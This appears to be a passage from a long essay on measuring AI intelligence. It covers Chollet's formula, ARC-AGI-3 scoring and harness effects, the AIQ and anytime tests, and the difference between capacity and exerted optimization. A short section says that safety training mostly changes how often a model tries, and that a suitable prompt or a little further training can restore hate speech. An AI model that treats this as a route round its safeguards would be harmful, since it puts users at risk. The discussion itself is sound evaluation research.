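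Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest programs that fits both points is "true if above zero", but this fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. Chollet acknowledges that this seems to conflict with Occam's razor, but answers that the shortest program for past situations may discard information that becomes useful later. If the shortest program also works in the evaluation, the generalization difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

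### The central formula

The full definition is

intelligence = the average, over the tasks in the chosen scope, of value × skill × the expected value of (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))

The value is the weight the tester gives the task, and the skill is the required level. The expectation covers the curricula the system might go through, and curricula that don't bring it to that level contribute nothing. A system that learns the task only half the time therefore loses about half of that task's contribution.

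Suppose three systems learn a task with a 100-bit solution, and value times skill is 1 for each. The quick learner starts with 20 relevant bits and gets the other 80 from its training. The slow learner also starts with 20 bits but has to receive the other 80 three times to learn them. The expert program starts with 95 bits because its programmers had nearly solved the task.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Contribution to score |
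|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Expert program | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three end up equally skilled, but the quick learner scores ten times as high as the expert program. Their priors and experience add up to the same total, so the difference comes entirely from generalization difficulty, which is low for the expert program because it has very little left to work out.

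Any relevant information in a language model's training text counts as prior knowledge if the tester is measuring the finished model, but as experience if the tester is measuring the algorithm that trained it.

Chollet notes that the formula leaves out the computation used to learn and exercise a skill, as well as the time, energy and risk involved. He suggests that others could add these as terms. He concentrates on the efficient use of information because he thinks it is the most useful target for AI research, and because using less information often saves energy and reduces risk too.

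Nobody can compute the formula, because all three ratios contain Kolmogorov complexities. Chollet writes only of optimizing "a computable approximation". The ratios also depend on the choice of reference machine, especially when the solution is short.

### Holding priors and experience fixed

Prior knowledge is impractical to measure, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. The system that needs less experience to reach that level is then the more intelligent one.

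Chollet designed the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with this in mind. They assume only *Core Knowledge*, which some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. It includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be compared and added. The puzzles use no language or learned symbols, such as arrows. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives about three examples. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

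The score is the share of puzzles solved, so the test limits experience without measuring how efficiently a system uses it. The test also matches the formula imperfectly, because in many puzzles the simplest rule that fits the examples seems to be the intended answer, which would make their generalization difficulty close to zero. The same is true of the letter series in the C-test, whose designers removed items with rival answers.

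The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that developers have probably given their models skill at these puzzles too through extensive practice, intentionally or not. A model can write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on its successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of practice puzzles, enough to cover most of what the private ones contain. As evidence, the paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In its reasoning, the model referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use these colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This strongly suggests that the model had seen such puzzles in training, though it doesn't show how much they had helped.

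### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, uses short games instead of puzzles and counts the actions a player needs. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo an action or select a cell. Nothing moves between turns. Nobody tells players what the keys do or how to win, so they have to find out by trying things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

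The foundation set up its own studio to make the games. The designers again assume only Core Knowledge, and they avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They test for novelty with a practical version of relative complexity. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. They also run random players for a million steps to check that nobody can beat any level after the first by luck.

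Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

For the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. It recorded 486 people on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, all for the first time, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. For each level, the testers ranked the people who completed it from fewest actions to most and used the median as the baseline. When the number of people was even, they used the higher of the two middle counts, such as the third of four.

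The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, which are the easier ones. Players completed every level in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. In one game, only two of 14 players succeeded. The baseline for later levels also leaves out people who got stuck earlier, so the machine is compared only with the people who got that far.

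### The scoring rule

An agent's score for a level it completes is

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)<sup>2</sup>, up to a cap

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the square, an agent that needed twice as many actions as people would score 50%, which the designers considered too generous.

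In practice, an agent that needs 100 actions would score zero, because the official testers save money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, or 50 in this case. The lowest score for completing a level is therefore 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1/21, the second 2/21 and the last 6/21. An agent that completes only the first five can score at most 15/21, or about 71%, however efficient it is. The overall score is the average over all games.

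The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives two versions of the cap. Its text limits a level score to 115%, but its equation limits the ratio to 1.15 *before* squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%. ARC Prize's scoring page gives 1.15 as the maximum score for a level, and a software update that ARC Prize published on 14 April 2026 raised the cap "from 100% to 115%". *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) also applies the cap after squaring. So the rule in use almost certainly caps the level score at 115%, and the equation is a mistake.

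The difference affects how far good levels can make up for a bad one. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on the first five levels of a six-level game. With a cap of 115%, it can use up to 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. With a cap of 132%, it can use nearly 2.3 times as many actions as the baseline. Under either cap, an agent can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, although *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a perfect score as showing that it did.

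ARC Prize raised the cap because a player could beat the human baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%. It kept a cap because an agent that found a two-action exploit in a 20-action level would otherwise score 10,000% on that level, which would dominate the average. But the cap gives almost no extra credit for the creative shortcuts that Yudkowsky wanted a measure to account for, since an agent reaches it by using just 7% fewer actions than people.

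### From half a percent to 63%

At release, the best score on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The models played through a minimal harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which passed them each frame and carried their own replies forward. ARC Prize now uses a similar one, the Standard harness, to compare models from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with it, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns, but that figure isn't comparable with the others.

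With that second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. Instead, the best models tend either to fail to work out how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

If this pattern holds, counting actions adds less information than the designers hoped, because most of the difference between models comes from which levels they complete. A forum critic writing as momom2 had already complained that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure, since it penalizes anything below human efficiency and doesn't distinguish between levels of efficiency above it. Astra's result supports the second part of the complaint, because under the cap it would have scored almost the same if it had used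 10% fewer actions than people on each level instead of about half as many.

The scoring also assumes that the games hold prior knowledge fixed, which is doubtful. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models whose training data end before the release of ARC-AGI-3 reach at most 30% with the official basic harness. Newer models may have learned from the public games or from imitations of them, or they may be better models.

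People also start with eyesight, which no list of Core Knowledge gives a model. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a public game as a grid of 4,096 numbers, and it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When he gave it the same position as a picture, it finished in 12 to 24. This was a single trial, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper denies that the number format limits models, because some can win in that format with a strategy written by people. But such a strategy may supply the knowledge that the model couldn't extract from the numbers.

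### Free thinking

Only actions that affect the game count toward the score, so an agent can reason for hours, write programs or simulate thousands of possible moves without lowering it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that action efficiency combines data, time, computation and risk in a single number. That is reasonable for data and risk, since every action reveals something and may lead to a loss, but it can't be right for computation that the score doesn't count.

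Zeng and colleagues show how an agent can exploit this. In their system, Schema, a language model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far, then searches for a winning sequence inside the program, where moves don't count toward the score. On the public games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in an ordinary coding set-up. In a separate test on the ten hardest public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full system and 59.2% without the planning tools. In one level, planning reduced the number of actions from 233 to 65. The score penalizes brute force, as its designers say, but only in the game itself.

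The score therefore measures how little an agent needs to interact with an unfamiliar game when there is no penalty for thinking. Chollet's formula measures something similar, since it also leaves out computation. The score also resembles Legg and Hutter's measure, in which the environment does not change until the agent acts.

The number of actions only roughly measures experience, though, because it includes the actions a player would need even with full knowledge of the rules. Suppose a level takes 10 actions once the solution is known, and people need another 10 to work it out. An agent that needs 30 exploratory actions uses 40 in total, while people use 20, so it scores 25%. If the solution takes 40 actions and the exploration stays the same, the agent uses 70 actions, people use 50, and the agent scores 51%. It learned no faster in the longer level, but exploration made up a smaller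 part of its total. The designers have estimated the fewest actions each level requires, so they could subtract these and score only the exploration.

The designers reply that experience and computation are different and that most benchmarks measure only computation. Their leaderboard also shows costs, so readers can see when an agent's computation is very expensive, even though the expense doesn't lower its score. In the public competition, they limit computation to one graphics processor for nine hours. Banwait reports an official score of 16.53% under those limits. Counting actions also lets them compare agents with people, whose thoughts nobody can count. Thinking didn't lower the human players' scores either, although the testers stopped each game after 30 minutes.

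This is a good answer as long as people read the score and the cost together. It doesn't show that Astra is more efficient than people in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, praising "how efficiently it learns". That is true of the actions Astra needed, but it doesn't account for the computation.

However, more thinking doesn't always raise the total cost. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning and 62.7% at maximum, while the cost of the whole run fell from about $48,000 to $26,000. ARC Prize doesn't explain the fall, but it may be because a model that works out a game in fewer turns reads fewer frames.

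## Estimating a universal score by sampling environments

People designed every game in ARC-AGI-3. A tester can instead draw random programs and use them as environments. An agent's average score over such a sample estimates its universal intelligence, although every practical version of this test changes the definition somewhat.

Drawing programs at random applies the weights automatically. If a tester tosses a coin for each bit of a program, each extra bit halves the program's chance of being drawn, so the tester can take a plain average of the results without calculating K. The average counts every program that produces a given environment, but the shortest one contributes the most.

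### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness built a test of this kind in 2011 and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It works as follows:

1. Draw a random program in a small programming language.
2. Discard the program if it never reads the agent's actions, never produces output, or takes more than 1,000 steps to respond in any cycle.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of cycles and record its reward.
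4. Repeat with new programs, average the results and report the margin of error.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If an agent's results vary between programs with a standard deviation of 50 points, 100 programs give an average accurate to about 10 points either way, and 10,000 programs narrow this to 1 point. This margin accounts for the random choice of programs, but not for the effects of the choice of language or the number of cycles.

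The language is Urban Müller's BF, which has eight one-character instructions. They move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read input, write output, and start or end a loop. The agent's actions go onto the input tape. The first number the program writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. A random bit also determines whether all the rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

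AIQ also drops the cap on total reward, because nobody can tell in advance whether a random program will stay within it. Legg and Veness count all cycles equally rather than replace the cap with discounting, which would give the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

They used several techniques to get more accuracy from the same amount of computation. In the most effective one, they sorted programs into groups by features such as length, drew more from the groups where results varied most, and weighted each group by its true probability. This made the test about four times as efficient. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that some of the luck cancelled out. When comparing two agents, they used the same programs for both, so that neither got an easier sample.

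They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 cycles per program, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

- *Random* scored zero, as intended.
- *Freq* usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
- *Q(0)* is a simple form of Q-learning, a method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
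- *Q(λ)* is a more general form that also gives earlier actions credit for a reward.
- *HLQ(λ)* is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- *MC-AIXI* approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. With fewer cycles, all the scores fell and MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. The ranking therefore depends partly on when the tester stops, and the theory doesn't specify a stopping point.

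*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the experiments. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of possible actions also seemed to affect the results, whereas Legg and Veness had reported no qualitative effect. Vadinský still considers the test reliable overall. His review of the alternatives, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), concludes that it was the most suitable practical candidate at the time. But the disagreement over MC-AIXI is awkward, because a test of general intelligence most needs to be dependable for the strongest agents.

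### A test that adapts to its subject

AIQ draws from the same mixture of environments for every agent, however weak or strong. The anytime test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010 instead adjusts the environments to the agent, and it uses only environments that meet two conditions.

Each environment must be *balanced*, meaning that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and random play has an expected average of zero. A positive score therefore means the subject did better than chance. In one example, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and the subject presses one of three buttons to choose a cell. The subject gains 1 for choosing the white ball's cell and loses 1 for choosing the black ball's. The white ball appears in the first cell half the time, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. Always pressing the second or the third averages −0.25,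 and random pressing averages zero.

Each environment must also be *reward-sensitive*, meaning that the subject can always affect its rewards within a set number of actions. A mistake may do permanent damage, but it can't make all later choices irrelevant. This excludes the "hell" that Leike and Hutter used in their argument against AIXI. It also excludes draughts with ordinary scoring, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest fixing this by giving more points for losing later.

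The test then runs like this:

1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment of about that complexity and let the subject play until the slot ends.
3. Multiply the complexity by 1 + r/2, where r is the average reward in that slot.
4. Make the next slot 50% longer.
5. Continue until the tester stops the test. The score is the average of all the values of r.

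The third step removes the benefit of failing on purpose to get easier environments. For example, a reward of 0.5 raises the complexity from 10 to 12.5, and the subject would then need a reward of −0.4 to bring it back to 10.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also had to prevent a subject from cheating by acting at random until its average happened to be positive and then stopping. They therefore count a smaller share of its actions the longer it stays idle. If it makes ten moves in the first second of a ten-second slot and then stops, only the first move counts.

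The rule for time slots puts slow subjects at a large disadvantage. If a person needs a second to act, the first 35 slots are too short and they score zero in each. Those slots take only three seconds in total, but the zeros stay in the average. A 20-minute test has time for 49 complete slots, so even a person who earned the maximum reward in the other 14 would score only 0.29. Speed matters less in longer tests, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say, but even after 49 days the zeros would be half of the scores in the average. A tester who knows roughly how fast the subject is can start with a longer slot. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts actions instead of time, and suggest giving both versions to an unknown subject. A low score on the timed version and a high score on the other would indicate a slow but intelligent subject.

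### Twenty people against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) write in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that checking random programs for balance and reward-sensitivity takes an enormous amount of computation and may be impossible. They therefore designed a family of environments that always meets both conditions. Two characters called Good and Evil move around a network of cells, leaving positive and negative rewards. Both follow the same movement pattern, so their effects on a random player cancel out on average.

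In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test, without time slots or adaptation to the subject, to 20 university staff and doctoral students and to a standard Q-learning program. Each person played in seven environments, which had three to nine cells and lasted 20 to 80 steps, and the program played in the same ones. Neither the people nor the program knew in advance which character was Good.

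| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward between people and Q-learning wasn't statistically significant, but the study had too few people to show that the two were equal. The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. Even so, if people are much more intelligent than Q-learning, as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues assume, a test of general intelligence should have shown a large human lead.

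One explanation is that the set-up favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two settings, running 1,000 sessions for each, and kept the combination that worked best in this kind of environment. The people had no similar preparation.

The test may also have been too short and too easy to bring out human abilities, though Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that a longer test would help people, who already found some of the patterns very difficult. Q-learning, however, needs many steps to learn, and eighty were probably too few to show what it could do. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo ran it for 10,000 steps in an environment with eight cells. Its average reward slowly rose to about 0.625, compared with about 0.5 for a simple program that moved to Good's cell whenever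 Good was next to it. Longer exercises might therefore have put Q-learning clearly ahead.

Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think the main problem may be the choice of environments, which offered no rich interaction and little chance to build on earlier knowledge. This explanation seems the most convincing because it accounts for the tie without our having to assume that people were unlucky or badly prepared. But it relies on a prior belief about who is more intelligent. If testers change the environments whenever people do badly, the test can no longer show that people are less general than they think.

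### How a sample can mislead

Very simple environments can dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that with weights of 2<sup>−K</sup>, about 16 environments with complexities of 4 bits or less would have 95% of the weight. A tester would keep drawing the same few environments, and many would give constant rewards, which can't distinguish any two agents. The problem was milder in AIQ, where programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the valid ones. The grouping technique cut their share of the sample to 20% but not their influence on the score, because each group keeps its true weight. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible.

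The sampled environments also lack other intelligent agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a random program has almost no chance of containing any, although people and other animals evolved among competitors and partners. They cite a study in which young children and chimpanzees dealt with the physical world similarly well, but the children were better at dealing with others. A test without other agents would miss that difference. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose testing agents alone and then putting agents of similar intelligence into the environments together. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) examines how the other agents' intelligence affects such a test. A subject's score in such a test would depend on its companions, which brings back the reference population that universal tests were supposed to avoid.

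The programming language can favour some learners, as with any reference machine. Legg and Veness note that a list-based language like Lisp would favour agents that handle lists well. They suggest that a complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics might represent the real world better, but it would be much harder to build. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) propose drawing random games from a language designed to describe games. They deliberately accept a bias to make the environments more meaningful to people.

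Counting interaction cycles does not measure how long an agent spends thinking. MC-AIXI's AIQ rose consistently when Legg and Veness let it simulate more possible futures before each action, but the score did not account for the extra computation. Schaul and colleagues would give each agent limited time and preferably let the environment continue while the agent thinks. They reject dividing reward by the resources used because a "hyperactive" agent could act randomly at great speed and have its small reward multiplied by a large number. They also let the agent decide when to end an unscored learning phase and begin the evaluation, so that it can explore without lowering its score.

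### Language models

A language model could take the AIQ test if a tester sent it the observations and rewards as text. But running 10,000 programs for 100,000 cycles each would require a billion decisions, or a million dollars at a tenth of a cent per decision. A model that learned quickly would need fewer cycles, though the tester would then have to justify the shorter limit.

Recent tests for language models use the same mathematics with a simpler task. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues test how well leading models compress and predict data as the problems become more complex. They argue that algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity, provides a standard independent of human questions and answers. In Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE, from 2026, models also have to continue sequences. These tests take much less computation than AIQ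 but, like the original C-test, don't require a model to explore.

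## Telling capacity from optimization exerted

All of these tests estimate what a system can do from what it did, but the two can differ. Deep Blue has no hands, so it can't win a game unless someone moves the pieces for it. A gifted student who doesn't care about an exam may hand in a blank paper. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagines telling the village idiot the password to a huge abandoned bank account. The idiot can now get many things that Einstein can't, but is no cleverer than before. A tester who looks only at outcomes would overestimate the idiot's intelligence and underestimate the abilities of Deep Blue and the student.

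Yudkowsky's bits measure *exerted optimization*, which is what a system brought about on a given occasion. *Capacity* is what it could achieve under stated conditions. Suppose a puzzle has eight positions and a machine always leaves it in the best one, which scores 3 bits. Over ten scrambles, the machine exerts 30 bits in total, but it hasn't become a better solver. A second machine sometimes reaches the best position and otherwise the second-best, which scores 2 bits. If its first run ends in the best position, its score matches the first machine's, and only further runs will tell them apart.

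The optimization a system exerts can also fall far short of its capacity because its goal requires little. Another reader describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere to power its checks that the coin is gone.

A claim about capacity is therefore a claim about what a system would achieve with a given goal, tools and budget if it made a full effort. Deep Blue would win most of its games if someone moved its pieces, the student would pass if she tried, and the idiot would achieve very little without the password.

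Conditional claims are easy to abuse. When Yudkowsky's readers discussed whether Deep Blue needs a way to move its pieces, one joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player that merely couldn't communicate. The cases differ in how much the missing part has to do. An assistant who moves Deep Blue's pieces only has to read coordinates, while anyone interpreting for the tree would have to choose every move, since the tree contributes nothing to the choice.

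### How the definitions fill in the conditions

Yudkowsky's bit count measures the optimization a system exerts given its own preferences, the tools it has and how hard it happens to try. The idiot's score therefore includes what the bank account contributes. Dividing by resources would correct for some of this. Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which human engineers get evolution's budget, goes further because it is already a claim about capacity.

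Legg and Hutter's measure is hypothetical, since an agent will never encounter most of the environments in the sum. The measure assumes that every agent has a working connection to each environment, so Deep Blue's lack of hands doesn't matter. The password helps only in the few environments that contain the bank. But the student still scores badly, because she doesn't care about the reward.

Chollet defines a system's *potential* at a task as the skill of the best program it could produce after an ideal curriculum, so bad teaching doesn't lower a child's potential. One version of his intelligence formula uses this skill level instead of one the tester sets. Chollet assumes that the system aims to produce skilled programs and doesn't try to explain why it would, so a lack of effort can't arise in his framework. Nobody knows the ideal curriculum, so observed skill gives only a lower bound on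 potential.

### Wealth, authority and cooperation

People can get results through power, as they can through money, without being clever. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. Someone replied that this would make the most powerful politicians the most intelligent people. Patel concludes that, by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to collaborate. The benefits of an individual's intelligence often go to other people. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

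This is a good objection to judging intelligence by outcomes. It is much weaker against a conditional definition like Legg and Hutter's, because Stalin wouldn't control the Soviet state in a new environment.

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied to Hanson's similar worry that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from the work of clever engineers. That is true, but the engineers did most of the optimization, and the buyer only chose the phone.

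A better reply is that people need intelligence to gain power and use it well. A comment on Patel's essay points out that a brilliant physicist may be an idiot about social matters, so a test of abstract reasoning leaves out something important. We can separate skill at gaining and using power from the power someone already has by comparing people who start in the same position. If two people inherit identical companies, and one doubles the profits while the other goes bankrupt, the inheritance can't explain the difference. Luck still might, so a tester would need many pairs. A politician's rise from obscurity is also just one trial, and equally able rivals may have failed.

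### Succeeding when it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply conditional reasoning to AI models. They hold, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried.

Harding and Sharadin think that AI researchers usually use a simpler definition, under which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt. A model can therefore have an ability and still fail when a question is badly worded. But a model can also meet this definition through successes that have nothing to do with the ability. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. Memorization is a more serious problem because it can produce a high score on a whole test. Harding and Sharadin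 cite research which found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a well-known dataset of causes and effects.

They count an answer as an attempt at addition if the aim of adding explains it better than any other aim does, so "trying" doesn't imply that a model has intentions. They suggest a two-part test. The answer should change when something that matters to the sum changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the plus sign becoming the word "plus". The model that answers 57 to everything fails the first part. A model that adds badly can pass both, because an attempt needn't succeed.

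The test works less well for tasks like translation, where almost any change to the text matters. Harding and Sharadin also accept that behaviour alone may not reveal the best explanation, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

The condition about trying helps explain the effects of safety training. Developers often train a model on people's preferences between its answers, which makes it produce hate speech much less often, but a suitable prompt or a little further training can bring it back. Harding and Sharadin infer that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, not whether it would succeed. Similarly, a perfect filter on a model's answers would remove a harmful ability from the product, but the model behind the filter would still have it.

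A model that never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt, would be a harder case. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the definition could also require the attempt to be practically available, meaning that the model has some real probability of trying.

Their definition requires only one favourable set of conditions, so a genuine success shows that the model can do the task. A failure is much less informative, because the model might have succeeded with a prompt, tool or budget that the tester didn't try, and nobody can try them all. If luck and memorization don't explain a score of 30%, the model can do at least that well, but it might do far better with a different set-up.

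### One model, several scores

In early tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with a purpose-built harness on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% either way. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen.

The results on TR87 and BP35 show that the harness helped in one game and not in the other. The paper concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but these two results don't show that, because neither game is among the three the paper names.

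The 0.0% on TR87 understates what Opus 4.6 can do, since the model can play that game well with the right harness. But the 97.1% also reflects the work of the people who designed the harness. To show how much a harness can contribute, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Any model would get 100% with it, so the score doesn't measure the model's capacity. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a model with especially complex software around it as a new model. On that view, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with the harness may have different capacities. Neither score on BP35 rules out success with a different harness.

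The two harnesses that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra contain no strategies for the games. They differ in what Astra can remember. Besides Astra's own notes, the second harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize published results for both on the same day:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
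| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. When both harnesses run at the same level, the gap between them ranges from about 80 points at low effort to 36 at maximum effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long conversations instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI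 benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

TNW goes too far in attributing Astra's 99.9% to the harness and not the model, because similar settings got Sol only to 38.3%, and on easier games. The better explanation is that the Provider Adapter lets Astra use abilities it already has. The 99.9% is therefore the better estimate of Astra's capacity when it can remember its reasoning, while 62.7% shows how well it does with only its own notes. ARC Prize says, reasonably, that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but this is a claim about capacity under one condition.

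ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code. This is sensible when comparing Astra with people, but Astra wrote these tools itself, so they are better evidence of its own capacity than a strategy somebody else supplied.

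### Testing for capacity

An evaluator can't try every set of conditions, but can avoid relying on just one. These steps follow Harding and Sharadin's procedure, with some additions:

1. State which tasks the claim covers, and whether it is about the model alone or the model with particular software.
2. Vary the prompts, tools, memory settings and budget, and look for the best conditions for each model separately.
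3. Separate failed attempts from answers that weren't attempts at the task, and report how many there were of each. A model that attempts only ten questions in a thousand may get them all right because they are easy.
4. Alter the questions to expose memorized answers and lucky shortcuts.
5. If the model still fails, give it a little extra training on the task. Quick success suggests that it already had most of the ability.
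6. Report the results for every budget and set-up, along with the conditions.

The last step matters because more effort doesn't always raise a score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored half as much at low effort as with no reasoning. Someone who tested only those two levels might conclude that reasoning lowers Astra's score, although its best score came at maximum effort. The ARC Prize leaderboard avoids this by plotting the same model at several reasoning levels and labelling the harness.

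Testers often give every model the same prompt, but a prompt that suits one model can hold another back. So for the second step, Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each of them best. However, the best score from many attempts is partly luck. If a tester tries 50 equally good prompts, one will beat the rest by chance. It is therefore safer to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report the score on another. Each model should also get a similar amount of tuning, unlike in the contest between Q-learning and people, where only the program was prepared.

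The conditions under which a model performs best aren't always the relevant ones. If a company's customers will only be able to choose questions from a fixed menu, the company should test the model with that menu, because customers can't change the prompt or the settings.

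## What scores of goal achievement leave out

Even when each system is tested under its best conditions, the scores measure only how well it reaches goals. Some critics think intelligence also depends on how a system gets its answers, or on whether it can choose sensible goals. Others doubt that intelligence is a single thing.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Block's machine passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a table of possible conversations. Block concludes that intelligence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on how it behaves. A table could also score extremely high on the universal intelligence measure if it stored enough of AIXI's early actions.

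Legg and Hutter accept this result because they care about how well a machine works. They give a similar answer to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man producing Chinese replies from a rulebook without understanding a word. They argue that Υ already reflects understanding if it improves performance in some environment, and they don't see how anyone could define it if it never does. This position is consistent, but it doesn't quite answer Block, who asked whether the table is intelligent rather than whether it is useful.

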